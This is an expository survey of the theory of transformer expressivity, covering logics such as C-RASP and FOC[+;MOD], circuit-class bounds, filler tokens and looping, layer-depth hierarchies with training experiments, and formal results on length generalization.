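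Chiang and colleagues proved that FOC[+;MOD] can define every language recognized by a fixed-precision softmax transformer, and that softmax transformers with unlimited precision can recognize every language definable in FOC[+;MOD]. The theorem does not show that either containment is an equality. Yang and Chiang later adapted the proof of the first containment to TL[#].

Yang and Chiang point out that the lower bound uses little of a transformer. Every sentence of the logic has an equivalent with a single position variable, so the matching transformer has only two layers and uses the output of attention at only one position.

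The logic's insensitivity to order also explains why it cannot define Dyck-1. The proof swaps two brackets M positions apart, where M can be any common multiple of the moduli in the sentence. If the moduli are 2 and 3, M can be 6, and the string can be six opening brackets followed by six closing ones. Positions 6 and 12 have the same remainders for both moduli, so swapping their symbols leaves every count in the sentence unchanged. For example, the number of opening brackets at even positions is still three. The swap turns the balanced string `(((((())))))` into `((((())))))(`, which is unbalanced because it ends with an opening bracket, but the sentence has the same truth value on both.

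TL[#] contains everything that FOC[+] can define, and with added remainder tests it contains FOC[+;MOD].

### An upper bound for log-precision transformers

The known upper bounds for softmax transformers lie well above C-RASP. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2023) that FO(M), first-order logic with majority quantifiers, defines every language that a log-precision transformer recognises. Such a transformer stores each number in O(log n) bits, where n is the input length, which is enough to count to n and to represent 1/(i + 1) at every position i.

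A circuit can simulate one layer using lookup tables and threshold gates. Each feed-forward network or attention score depends on a fixed number of coordinates, which total about c log₂ n bits. Its truth table has about n^c rows, so a polynomial-size circuit can store it. Only the sum over positions needs threshold gates, which can add n numbers by counting bits, as TL[#] does. Another table handles the division. Because the number of layers is fixed, the complete circuit has constant depth.

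The translation must also show that the wiring is regular enough for a formula to describe it, which is easier because the transformer uses the same parameters at every position. A 1990 theorem of Mix Barrington, Immerman and Straubing shows that TC⁰ circuits with sufficiently regular wiring recognise exactly the languages definable in FO(M) with the bit predicate. In 2025, Merrill and Sabharwal used an equivalent version of this logic, with a quantifier over pairs of positions that makes the bit predicate unnecessary.

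With more precision, the table method fails because a table for n input bits already has 2^n rows, so circuits must carry out the arithmetic itself. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) reports that Chiang later proved that fixed-depth softmax transformers stay in uniform TC⁰ even when their numbers have polynomially many bits. Chiang's result also covers average-hard attention without rounding.

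These theorems leave a large gap above C-RASP. FO(M) can express integer multiplication, for instance, and Yang and Chiang suspect that C-RASP cannot.

### What lies between C-RASP and TC⁰

Average-hard attention combines counting with lookup. It can simulate S-RASP, which recognises MAJORITY with running sums and the flip-flop language with a lookup. Barceló and colleagues proved that average-hard attention can also recognise every language definable in LTL(C, +), a temporal logic with counting and addition. According to Yang and Chiang, this logic strictly contains TL[#].

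An average-hard head can also look up a position by its number. Merrill and Sabharwal represent a number z by the direction of the vector (z, 1). When two of these vectors are scaled to length 1, their dot product is 1 if the numbers are equal and less than 1 otherwise. A transformer needs no positional encoding for this, because attention with a start symbol and a mask can compute i/(i + 1) and 1/(i + 1), which form a vector in the same direction as (i, 1).

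This gives average-hard attention a way to recognise PARITY. The last position counts the 1s to get a total c, then searches for a position j with 2j = c, treating the start symbol as position 0. The head's best match is exact if and only if c is even. Later steps can check whether it is exact by comparing the vector for 2j with the one for c.

Softmax attention can approximate such a lookup by dividing the scores by a small enough temperature τ. If the highest score exceeds every other score by at least a gap γ, all the other positions together receive at most n·e^(−γ/τ) of the weight. For γ = 1 and n = 1000, a temperature of 1/14 keeps their share below 0.1 percent.

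The gap between scores may shrink as strings get longer. For the position lookup, the scores at positions 9 and 10 differ by about 0.00006 when the target is position 10. At positions 99 and 100, the difference is about 0.000000005 when the target is position 100. Keeping the weight on all other positions below 0.1 percent in a 100-token string would require a temperature of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Strobl, Chiang and Angluin) relates the temperature this method needs to the gap. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact version for log precision, where a low enough temperature makes the remaining weights so small that rounding removes them. The temperature there is a parameter that may depend on the input length. It is still unclear whether a softmax transformer with the same parameters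 at every length can simulate average-hard attention in general.

Yang, Strobl, Chiang and Angluin used another method, positional encodings, for several temporal logics. The flip-flop language shows how this method can work with ordinary softmax. Let position j have score 2j and value 1 for b, −1 for a and 0 for e. Each position then has e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the one before it, so the latest a or b outweighs all earlier ones combined. The head returns about 0.014 on `abee` and about −0.10 on `bae`, and the sign gives the correct answer in both cases.

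This does not contradict the equivalence with C-RASP, which assumes fixed precision and no positional encodings. But the score 2j needs more bits as the string grows, so fixed precision cannot represent it for all string lengths.

Softmax transformers can also go beyond C-RASP, which can add and subtract counts but not multiply them. In *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025), Sälzer and colleagues proved that these transformers can test any Boolean combination of polynomial inequalities between symbol counts, even without masking or positional encodings.

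To multiply two counts, a transformer first uses an unmasked head to compute the proportion of b's in the whole string and store it at every position. A feed-forward network keeps this number where the symbol is an a and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. A second head averages the results, which gives the proportion of a's times the proportion of b's. Other products work the same way, so a transformer can test whether the square of the number of a's exceeds the number of b's times the number of c's. With three a's, two b's and four c's, it compares 9/81 with 8/81. At fixed precision, rounding would make such close fractions equal in long enough strings.

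The table shows how the classes treat three test languages. The average-hard transformers in the last row have log precision.

| Formalism | Place among circuit classes | Flip-flop | MAJORITY | PARITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-RASP | Strictly inside AC⁰ | Yes | No | No |
| C-RASP | Inside linear-size TC⁰, incomparable with AC⁰ | No | Yes | No |
| Two-way counting logic | Uniform linear-size TC⁰ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
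| Masked average-hard attention | Inside TC⁰ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Filler tokens turn bounds into equalities

On a string of n tokens, a transformer with a fixed number of heads and layers compares only about n² pairs of positions, whereas TC⁰ circuits can have any polynomial number of gates, such as n¹⁰. This makes it hard to prove that an ordinary transformer can recognise everything in TC⁰. To get more computation, theorists append filler tokens, such as a row of dots, which contain no information about the input but each give the transformer another vector to compute with.

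Merrill and Sabharwal use filler tokens to evaluate formulas. On an input of length n, a formula's k variables can be assigned positions in n^k ways, so they add one token for each assignment. Suppose the input is `aab` and the formula is true when positions x and y hold different symbols for a majority of pairs (x, y). The transformer then gets nine filler tokens, one for each pair from (1, 1) to (3, 3).

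The token for (1, 3) uses two heads to look up the symbols at positions 1 and 3, which are an a and a b, so the condition is true. The condition also holds for (2, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 2), but not for the other five pairs. In the next layer, a head averages the nine truth values and gets 4/9, so the majority formula is false. For a quantifier inside a larger formula, a token averages only over the assignments that match its own on the other variables.

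Formulas of this kind define every language in uniform TC⁰, so average-hard transformers with polynomially many filler tokens recognise all of these languages. The earlier upper bounds show that they recognise no others. The construction uses future masking, no positional encodings and the same parameters for every input length.

London and Kanade instead use filler tokens to simulate the circuit directly. Some tokens stand for gates and others for the wires between them, and positional encodings describe how they connect. Two transformer layers compute one circuit layer. The first copies each gate's output to its outgoing wires, and the second sums the inputs to each receiving gate. A feed-forward network then applies the gate's threshold.

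This construction gives all of TC⁰ with log precision. With constant precision it gives exactly AC⁰, because London and Kanade round after every addition and clamp any total that is too large. If the largest total is 3, the transformer can distinguish 0, 1 and 2 inputs but not 3 from 300. This is enough for an OR gate, which needs at least one true input, and for an AND gate, which needs zero false ones, but not for a majority gate.

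By contrast, fully rounded softmax without filler tokens matches only LTL with "previously". Filler tokens are only one reason for the difference. London and Kanade also let the width of the vectors grow with log n, so that each position can store its own number in binary. Svete and colleagues show that, in general, the equality requires the width times the number of bits per coordinate to be at least proportional to log n, since otherwise a vector cannot distinguish n positions.

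If this condition holds and there are polynomially many filler tokens, the choice between softmax and average-hard attention no longer matters. Nor does additional width or precision beyond log n, up to polynomial limits. The class depends only on whether precision grows with n and on how often the model repeats its layers:

| Depth | Constant precision | Log or polynomial precision |
|---|---|---|
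| Fixed | AC⁰ | TC⁰ |
| Proportional to (log n)^d, for d ≥ 1 | ACᵈ | TCᵈ |

These results allow a different transformer for each input length, as long as a machine with logarithmic memory can construct it. A model with growing width cannot use one fixed set of parameters for all lengths.

London and Kanade also proved that filler tokens are sometimes necessary. A circuit of some fixed polynomial size can simulate an ordinary constant-precision transformer, but for every fixed polynomial, AC⁰ contains functions that need larger circuits. If each input length may have its own unrelated transformer, transformers without filler tokens therefore cannot compute every function in AC⁰. For uniform transformers, the proof gives only a weaker separation, at a fixed depth and with more than polynomially many filler tokens. Svete and colleagues conjecture that uniform transformers of realistic size also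 cannot compute every function in AC⁰ or TC⁰ without filler tokens.

In London and Kanade's experiments, two-layer transformers with future masking learned PARITY when they had filler tokens and appeared unable to learn it without them. The filler tokens come after the input, so each one can attend to the whole string.

### Looping adds depth

Filler tokens let a transformer do more work in parallel, but not take more steps in sequence. A looped transformer takes more sequential steps by applying the same block of layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that average-hard transformers with about (log n)^d repetitions and polynomially many filler tokens recognise exactly TCᵈ, a class that allows circuit depth to grow with (log n)^d. Svete and colleagues extended this result to softmax attention and showed that constant precision gives ACᵈ.

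Graph connectivity illustrates the difference. To decide whether a path leads from one point to another, a transformer can join paths of length 1 into paths of length 2, then 4, then 8. After about log₂ n rounds, it has found every connection among n points. The proofs use this ability to convert other problems into circuit evaluation, which a looped transformer can solve one circuit layer at a time.

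Independent layers would give the same power if their number grew at the same rate. Looping provides this power without adding parameters, although it takes more time as the input grows.

### Composing permutations of five objects

The sequences of permutations that return five objects to their starting places form a regular language that may lie outside TC⁰. Many people believe a fixed-depth transformer cannot do this kind of tracking. The language provably lies outside the smaller classes, but the claim that it lies outside TC⁰ depends on an unproved conjecture.

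AC⁰ circuits cannot recognise this language. If the only permutations in the string are "leave everything in place" and "swap the first two objects", the string is in the language exactly when the number of swaps is even. A circuit for the language could therefore decide PARITY, which no AC⁰ circuit can do. B-RASP cannot recognise the language for the same reason.

C-RASP also fails, by the argument that excluded the flip-flop language, which does not depend on any conjecture. A formula cannot distinguish two strings that both start with a suitable string u and end with the identity permutation, but have different permutations, p and q, in between. If p undoes the effect of u and q does not, the formula should accept only the string with p.

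However, Barrington proved in 1989 that this language is among the hardest in NC¹. If TC⁰ circuits could recognise it, they could recognise everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be equal. Under suitable uniformity conditions, a fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many filler tokens and log precision can therefore track the five objects at every length if and only if TC⁰ equals NC¹. Even if the classes are equal, a transformer without filler tokens might fail, since it may not be able to use all of TC⁰.

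With looping, the conjecture is unnecessary. A looped transformer can compose the permutations in pairs, then compose the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in about log₂ n rounds.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026) still lists the separation of TC⁰ from NC¹ as unproved. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) reports that researchers know of no explicit problem that provably cannot be solved by TC⁰ circuits of any constant depth, and that they lack strong lower bounds even for circuits with three layers of threshold gates.

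AI systems have since solved several famous problems in complexity theory, but apparently not this one. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that an OpenAI model produced by 7 October. None of their titles refers to a separation of TC⁰ from NC¹.

In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It shows that circuits using only addition and multiplication need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a polynomial. Such circuits may be much weaker than ones built from logic gates. Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 24 November 2026) that the result does not provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

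## How many attention layers does a task need?

For transformers with hard attention, future masking and rightmost tie-breaking, the minimum number of layers needed to recognise a language equals the smallest nesting depth of "since" in any LTL formula that defines it. For the fixed-precision softmax transformers that match C-RASP, the minimum equals the smallest nesting depth of counts in any C-RASP program that defines the language. For every k, each kind of transformer can recognise some language with k + 1 layers that it cannot recognise with k.

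### Chains of lookups

The depth of a B-RASP program is the length of its longest chain of attention operations in which each operation uses the previous one's result. The program for shallow brackets has five attention operations but depth 3. A transformer can run `prev_open` and `next_close` together in the first layer, `open_before` and `close_after` in the second, and `accept` in the third.

Yang and colleagues had to adjust two of their translations to make the number of layers equal the program's depth. When they turn a program into a transformer, they run all operations of the same depth as separate heads in one layer, instead of giving each operation its own layers. When they turn a transformer into a program, they use the larger version that tests every possible score in parallel, because a bit-by-bit search would add a level for every bit. For each score v, one operation checks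 whether any visible position scores more than v, and another retrieves the value at the nearest position that scores exactly v. These operations don't depend on each other, so one layer becomes one level.

With depth preserved, results about nested temporal operators become results about layers. The one they use comes from Etessami and Wilke (2000), in *An Until Hierarchy and Other Applications of an Ehrenfeucht-Fraïssé Game*, and concerns a family of languages called STAIR. A string over {a, b, c} belongs to STAIR_k if it contains k a's with no b between them. Any number of c's may come between the a's. These formulas define the family:

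```
run_1   = Q_a
run_2   = Q_a ∧ (Q_c since run_1)
run_3   = Q_a ∧ (Q_c since run_2)
...
STAIR_k = run_k ∨ (1 since run_k)
```

The formula run_k is true at an a that completes a run of at least k a's. On `acacaba`, the third a completes a run of three, and the b then breaks the run:

```
         a  c  a  c  a  b  a
run_1    1  0  1  0  1  0  1
run_2    0  0  1  0  1  0  0
run_3    0  0  0  0  1  0  0
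```

The string is therefore in STAIR_3 but not in STAIR_4. In a transformer, the embedding supplies the first row and each further row takes one layer. One more layer searches the whole string for a position where run_k holds, so recognizing STAIR_k this way takes k layers.

To prove that fewer levels are not enough, Etessami and Wilke use a game on two strings. The first alternates runs of k a's with single b's. The second is the same except that its first run has k + 1 a's. In both strings, a long stretch of c's follows every a, and the first symbol has a marker. One player tries to expose a difference between the strings, and the other tries to hide it.

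In an "until" move, the first player moves the marker ahead in one string, and the second player answers in the other. The first player may then accept the new positions or challenge the answer by choosing a position that the answer skipped. The second player must match that position with one that the original move skipped. The first player wins when the markers stand on different symbols. If the second player can survive m such moves, no formula with "until" nested m deep distinguishes the strings.

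The second player starts one step behind on the longer staircase. If the first player jumps at least one step ahead, the second player catches up, and the two strings are identical from there on. If the first player moves less than a step, the second player copies the move. The first player can therefore climb only one step per move without letting the second player catch up, and needs k moves to reach the top, where one string has an a and the other a b. Moves to the next symbol do not help, because the stretches of c's are too long to cross that way.

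Etessami and Wilke do not count the operators "next" and "eventually" as levels, so by their count STAIR_k needs k − 1 levels. Yang and colleagues have only "since", so the final search also counts as a level and STAIR_k needs k. "Since" looks backward rather than forward, but this does not affect the count, because reversing a string never changes whether it belongs to STAIR_k. A hard-attention transformer of this kind therefore cannot recognise STAIR_k with k − 1 layers, however many heads it has.

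If some heads can also attend to the nearest match on the right, a transformer can start from the middle of a run and work outwards. Each additional layer still adds power, but the languages that separate the levels are staircases about twice as high. For transformers that can use every combination of masking and tie-breaking, the proof shows only that 2k + 1 layers can do more than k. This is because some of these lookups, such as finding the leftmost earlier match, take two nested temporal operators, so k layers may need a formula of depth 2k.

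### Alternating blocks

For softmax attention, the separating languages are simpler. L_k contains the strings with exactly k alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a block of a's. For example, L_3 is `a⁺b⁺a⁺`, which contains `aabba` but not `abab`. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang and colleagues prove that TL[#] formulas of depth k + 1 can define L_(k+1) but formulas of depth k cannot.

The first half only requires a formula. A string is in L_3 if it contains an a, a later b and a still later a, but does not contain b, a and b in that order. The first condition is:

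```
#[ Q_a ∧ #[ Q_b ∧ #[Q_a] ≥ 1 ] ≥ 1 ] ≥ 1
```

The second condition has the same form, and each further block adds one level. These formulas use counts only to check that something has happened at least once, which LTL can also do with "previously". The hard half of the theorem is proving that comparing exact counts cannot reduce the number of levels needed.

A depth-1 formula can compare the total numbers of a's and b's and test the last symbol, but it cannot otherwise detect order. The strings `aabb` and `abab` have the same totals and the same last symbol, so no depth-1 formula can accept `aabb` and reject `abab`. L_2 therefore needs depth 2.

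### Why depth 2 is not enough for three blocks

It is harder to construct strings that a depth-2 formula misclassifies, because its outer counts can depend on how the inner counts compare at each position. For example, it might have two inner conditions, "at least as many b's as a's so far" and "at least three b's so far".

One can draw a string as a grid path that starts at (0, 0) and moves one step right for each a and one step up for each b. After x a's and y b's, the path is at (x, y). The two conditions are then y ≥ x and y ≥ 3, and each is true on one side of a straight line. Every inner condition of a depth-2 formula over {a, b} divides the grid into two half-planes in this way, because it compares sums of the two counts.

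Both conditions are true everywhere in the rectangle with corners (1, 3) and (3, 5). The next two strings both reach its lower left corner by `abbb` and leave from its upper right corner by a final `a`. Inside the rectangle, the first path goes up and then right, while the second goes right and then up:

```
three blocks     a  b  b  b  b  b  a  a  a
b's ≥ a's        0  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1
b's ≥ 3          0  0  0  1  1  1  1  1  1

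five blocks      a  b  b  b  a  a  b  b  a
b's ≥ a's        0  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1
b's ≥ 3          0  0  0  1  1  1  1  1  1
```

An outer count can only combine these conditions with the current symbol. Inside the rectangle, the two strings have the same symbols in a different order, and the conditions don't change, so every outer count has the same total in both strings. For instance, each string has three a's at which both conditions hold. The formula must therefore accept both strings or reject both, although only the first is in L_3.

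A formula that also tests for "at least two a's so far" can distinguish these strings, but not `aabbbbbbaaa` and `aabbbbaabba`, whose paths differ only inside the rectangle from (2, 4) to (4, 6).

The cropping lemma guarantees that such a rectangle exists for any finite set of inner conditions. The proof starts with strings that have so many b's that the top edge of the grid lies well above every horizontal line, and uses a strip just below that edge. Each non-horizontal line crosses only a limited width of the strip. If the strip is at least three times as wide as the part a line crosses, the line misses the left third or the right third. Keeping the third it misses and repeating the step for each remaining line leaves a rectangle that no line crosses.

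The rectangle has to touch the top edge because a path that leaves the rectangle there has no b's left, so the rest of the string is a single block of a's. A path leaving a rectangle in the middle of the grid would need more b's to reach the end, which would add blocks.

### Removing one level at a time

For deeper formulas, the proof repeats this crop. Suppose that a formula of depth k defines L_(k+1), with k even. Yang and colleagues crop to a rectangle where the innermost comparisons are constant, and consider only strings with a fixed route into the rectangle and a fixed route out. At every position of such a string, the total numbers of a's and b's and the position number determine the truth value of each innermost comparison. One can therefore replace these comparisons with predicates that have no counts inside them. The new formula has depth k − 1 and is correct on all the strings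 that remain. (It also has to check that the string follows the fixed routes, which takes only one count.)

Each crop adds one block to the start of the string and none to the end. After k − 1 crops, the formula has depth 1 and the fixed start has k blocks, the last of which consists of b's. The formula cannot detect order within the remaining rectangle. If the b's come first inside it, they extend the last block and the whole string has k + 1 blocks. If the a's come first, the string has k + 3 blocks. The formula gives both strings the same answer, so it does not define L_(k+1). For odd k, a and b swap roles and the rectangles touch the right edge.

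Since the number of layers equals the formula's depth, k + 1 layers can recognise L_(k+1) but k layers cannot. Adding heads or widening the vectors does not help if the number of heads and the vector width stay fixed as the string grows. In the two-way counting logic, a formula can work inwards from both ends of the string, so L_(2k+1) needs only depth k + 1.

### Training transformers of different depths

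Yang and colleagues then trained transformers with 1 to 10 layers and no positional encodings on L_3 to L_12. For each language, they trained on 800 strings of 201 to 250 symbols and tested on strings of up to 400 symbols. They tried two vector widths and two learning rates.

At every position of a valid string, the models had to predict which symbols could come next, rather than accept or reject the string. In L_3, either letter may follow until the third block begins, and after that the string may continue with a or end. The models therefore only need to detect, at each position, whether the final block has begun.

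The prediction task is easier than recognition by two levels, because every input is a valid string. The model doesn't have to check that the string starts with a's or that it has few enough blocks, and the current symbol shows whether the current block consists of a's or b's. For L_3, it only has to check that the current symbol is an a and that a b has occurred, which takes depth 1. Depth 1 is not enough for L_4, because the prefixes `abab` and `aabb` have the same number of a's and b's and the same last symbol, but only the first has reached the fourth block. In general, depth k solves the prediction task for L_(k+2) but not for L_(k+3).

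In the table, a model gets credit for a string only if it is right at every position. A model that always predicts that the final block has not begun would score 0.

| Language | Predicted number of layers | Accuracy with one layer fewer (%) | Accuracy with the predicted number (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_3 | 1 | – | 100 |
| L_4 | 2 | 22 | 100 |
| L_5 | 3 | 51 | 100 |
| L_6 | 4 | 37 | 100 |
| L_7 | 5 | 49 | 100 |
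| L_8 | 6 | 75 | 95 |
| L_9 | 7 | 66 | 95 |
| L_10 | 8 | 77 | 96 |
| L_11 | 9 | 31 | 96 |
| L_12 | 10 | 27 | 62 |

For every language from L_3 to L_11, accuracy first reaches 95 percent at the predicted depth. The boundary is less sharp for the longer alternations. Accuracy on L_10 is still 77 percent with seven layers, one too few, and accuracy on L_12 is only 62 percent with ten layers, which should be enough.

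Neither mismatch contradicts the theorem, which states that a model with too few layers makes a mistake on some string, not on most strings. The result for L_12 suggests a problem with training, since a suitable ten-layer transformer exists. Adding layers also sometimes lowered accuracy, as on L_11, where it fell from 96 percent with nine layers to 89 percent with ten. Yang and colleagues mention width, the variety of training data and the training dynamics of deep models as possible factors.

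The theorem also does not fully explain the agreement in the table. The strings in the proof get longer as the formula gets more inner conditions, and a formula translated from a transformer with hundreds of coordinates can have an enormous number of these conditions. The proof therefore does not guarantee that a shallow model will make a mistake on any string as short as 400 symbols. A shallow model with the right parameters might handle all the test strings, but training did not produce one.

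### Positional encodings

The L_k languages no longer separate the levels if a head can attend to the preceding token. One layer can then mark every position whose symbol differs from the one before it, and a second layer can count the marks. A string that starts with the symbol a has k blocks exactly when there are k − 1 marks, so two layers are enough for every k. Language models often have heads that attend to the preceding token, so the depths in the table should not be read as requirements for such models.

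For transformers with positional encodings, Yang and colleagues use the languages E_k, which allow any number of filler symbols e anywhere in a string of L_k. They prove that k + 1 layers can recognise E_(k+1) but k layers cannot, even with sinusoidal encodings, rotary encodings (RoPE) or ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two positions.

For sinusoidal and rotary encodings, the proof assumes rational angles, as the theorem on hard attention did, so these encodings give only a position's remainder modulo fixed numbers. With ALiBi, the weights of distant tokens round to zero, so a head can attend only to a window of fixed size unless its distance penalty is zero.

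Suitably spaced filler makes both kinds of information useless. Suppose a formula tests position remainders modulo 2 and 3 and checks symbols at most two positions back. If we put six e's before the first letter and five after every letter, the letters are at positions 7, 13, 19 and so on. These positions all have remainder 1 for both moduli, and the two symbols before any letter are always e's. The remainder and look-back tests therefore add nothing to what the formula can determine about the order of the letters by counting.

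Yang and colleagues did not test these encodings in their experiments, because they expected the limits to appear only on extremely long inputs.

### Other results about depth

Two other groups have proved depth results for softmax transformers whose parameters may change with the input length n. Yang and colleagues describe the first, from *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), as a result about the "k-hop induction heads" problem. One hop goes from a token to the previous occurrence of the same token, then to the token right after it. In `bcaba`, a hop from the last a leads to the second b, and a second hop leads to c.

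The number of layers needed for k hops grows only with log k, because a transformer can join hops by repeated doubling, as in graph connectivity. Sixteen hops take about four rounds of doubling. Each position must store another position's address, which takes more bits as strings get longer, so a fixed-precision transformer cannot use this method at every length. The proof that fewer layers are not enough depends on a widely used but unproved conjecture about parallel computation.

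Etessami and Wilke found a similar reduction in first-order logic, which can define STAIR_k with quantifiers nested only about log k deep. The formula picks an a in the middle of the run and applies the same test to both halves. The test needs variables for the two ends of each half, and LTL has no variables.

*Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2025) proves the second result without assuming a conjecture. To apply k + 1 functions in sequence, a transformer with k layers needs a vector width that grows polynomially with the input length n, while one with k + 1 layers can do it with a width that grows like a power of log n. This limits even a transformer built for a single input length, if its width is modest. The theorem about L_k doesn't limit transformers built for a single length, but it applies at every fixed width and bears more directly on whether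 a trained model will keep working on longer inputs.

| Attention | Task | Layers needed | Depends on a conjecture | Same parameters at every length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique-hard (B-RASP) | Recognise STAIR_k | k | No | Yes |
| Fixed-precision softmax (C-RASP) | Recognise L_k | k | No | Yes |
| Softmax (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky) | Follow k hops | Proportional to log k | Yes | No |
| Softmax (Chen, Peng and Wu) | Apply k functions in sequence | k, unless the width grows polynomially with n | No | No |

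## Does having a counting program predict length generalization?

For small transformers trained from scratch, having a counting program predicts length generalization well. In one set of experiments on 25 tasks, transformers still worked on inputs up to three times the training length for exactly those tasks where researchers had found a C-RASP program. These programs could use simple facts about position as well as counts. A theorem partly explains the result, but it assumes an idealised learner that sees every short input and prefers simple solutions, instead of ordinary training.

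### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou and colleagues proposed the first version of this idea. A transformer without positional encodings applies the same parameters to strings of every length, so a model that learns a correct general algorithm from short strings will also solve long ones. They conjectured that this is likely to happen under three conditions:

- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
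- The solution is simple, meaning that one can write it in RASP-L.
- The training data is diverse enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits it but fails on longer inputs.

The conjecture assumes that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. Zhou and colleagues tested this against a rival assumption, that transformers learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits. They trained a transformer to output 1 only if all 20 bits of an input were 1, using training inputs whose last five bits were always 1. The lowest-degree polynomial ignores those five bits. The shortest RASP-L program searches the whole string for a 0, because ignoring part of the string would take extra code. The transformer was 100 percent accurate on test inputs whose only 0s were among the last five bits.

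RASP-L forbids arithmetic on position numbers, such as halving an index to find the middle of a string, because position vectors trained to support halving on 20 positions may not support it on 50. A program can only compare two indices or move to the next or previous one.

Zhou and colleagues found simple RASP-L programs for four tasks: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying strings without repeated symbols. Transformers generalized to longer inputs on all four. On the counting task, models trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect at 100, though they did not generalize at all if every training sequence had the same length. The researchers found no simple program for addition, PARITY, or copying strings with repeated symbols, and the models failed to generalize to longer inputs on these tasks. On addition and PARITY,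 they did no better than chance on inputs five tokens longer than those in training.

Changing the format of a task could let models succeed where they had failed. For addition, Zhou and colleagues labelled the digits with letters and had the model write the answer from right to left, as in `a5b4+a3b7>b1a9` for 54 + 37 = 91. Each carry then depends only on nearby information that the model can look up. With this format, most models trained on more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers, even with the longest possible chains of carries.

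Nobody could prove the conjecture in this form. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it is not fully formal and does not predict how far a model will generalize. RASP-L also had no complete formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task lacks a RASP-L program. A task counted as hard if the researchers had not found a simple program for it, and that judgement could change. For example, with the digit labels they found a longer program that writes sums in the usual order, and models learned to generalize on that task once the training data contained enough long carries.

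### One limit for many transformers

Huang, Yang and colleagues turned the idea into a theorem in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. The theorem covers transformers with no positional encodings (NoPE) and those with learned absolute positional encodings (APE), which add a separately trained vector at each position.

With APE, no single transformer can handle every length. A model for 200 tokens needs 200 position vectors, and vectors with a fixed number of coordinates and bits can distinguish only finitely many positions. For example, in a head that attends to the preceding token, the query at each position i must match the key at i − 1 and no other, which requires wider vectors as the context grows.

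Huang, Yang and colleagues represent a series of growing transformers with one mathematical object, a limit transformer. It has a fixed width, stores its parameters in a fixed number of bits and accepts inputs of any length. Each attention score includes an extra term φ(j, i), which depends only on the two positions. For a head that attends to the preceding token, φ is 1 when j = i − 1 and 0 otherwise. Because φ gives the scores that pairs of position vectors would produce, the width of those vectors no longer matters. Limit transformers are used only in proofs and are never trained or run.

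The theorem needs two conditions on positional information:

- Periodic: the position vectors repeat after a fixed number of positions, so they give only a position's remainder modulo that number.
- Local: φ depends only on the distance between the two positions and is zero beyond some fixed distance.

### The idealised learner

For each context length n, the learner receives the correct outputs for every input of length up to n/2. Its candidates are the transformers with context length n that reproduce all these outputs and use position the same way wherever the input starts. It picks a candidate whose complexity, as measured by a regularizer, is within 1/n of the lowest among them.

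The regularizer adds up the number of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the size of the parameters and the rank of the value matrices. This rank limits how much information a head can pass on. The regularizer does not penalise width. Its final term sums the squares of the attention scores that position vectors alone produce at each distance, which discourages a head from attending to a token only because it is, for example, exactly 70 positions back.

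The theorem states that a periodic and local limit transformer can express a target function if and only if two conditions hold. The first is that the regularizer stays bounded as n grows. The second is that, from some context length N₀ onwards, every transformer the learner picks is correct on all inputs up to length n. The second condition is length generalization, since the learner has seen only inputs up to length n/2. A version for NoPE uses limit transformers without any positional information.

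The proof works by elimination. The regularizer limits the number, size and precision of the limit transformer's ordinary parameters, which leaves finitely many settings for them. The function φ can also reach back only a bounded distance. If its reach kept growing with n, one could take a transformer that the learner picked for a much longer context and cut it down to n positions. The shortened transformer would still fit the training data for n, without the penalty for the more distant interactions. With limited precision, each of these interactions adds at least a fixed amount to the penalty, so for large n the learner's own choice would not be within 1/n of the lowest complexity, as it must be. The learner therefore chooses among only finitely many algorithms.

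Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some string, and the learner rejects the algorithm once n/2 reaches that string's length. After the last rejection, only correct algorithms remain.

This argument would fail without the limit on precision. For example, the test "α times the number of 1s is at least the number of 0s" gives the same answers with α = 1 and α = 1.01 on every string of up to 200 symbols. The answers first differ on a string with 100 ones and 101 zeros. If α could be any real number, some wrong value would fit any finite set of training data.

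The theorem gives no value for N₀, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no algorithm can compute a bound on it for C-RASP in general. The theorem also does not rule out generalization from n/2 to n for functions that limit transformers cannot express. For those functions, Huang, Yang and colleagues prove only that the learner keeps failing if the training length grows slowly enough compared with n.

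### C-RASP with positional relations

To find out which tasks the theorem covers, Huang, Yang and colleagues added two kinds of positional relation to C-RASP. A periodic relation tests a position's remainder, for example whether i is even. A local relation restricts a count to positions at a given distance from i. This program uses a local relation to test whether a string contains `ab`:

```
after_a(i) := #[j ≤ i, j = i − 1] Q_a(j)
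ends_ab(i) := Q_b(i) ∧ after_a(i) ≥ 1
num_ab(i)  := #[j ≤ i] ends_ab(j)
accept(i)  := num_ab(i) ≥ 1
```

Every program in this extended language translates into a periodic and local limit transformer. Ordinary counts use uniform attention, as in the translation for plain C-RASP. A local count has to single out one position among up to N, which the transformers in this theory can do because they multiply all attention scores by log N. With base-2 logarithms, the chosen position gets about N^1.44 times the weight of any other. It therefore gets more than half of the total weight for every N, and at least 88 percent when N = 100, so a feed-forward network can recover the value at that position.

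A program in the extended language therefore guarantees that the idealised learner will generalize with APE. If the program uses no positional relations, the learner will also generalize with NoPE.

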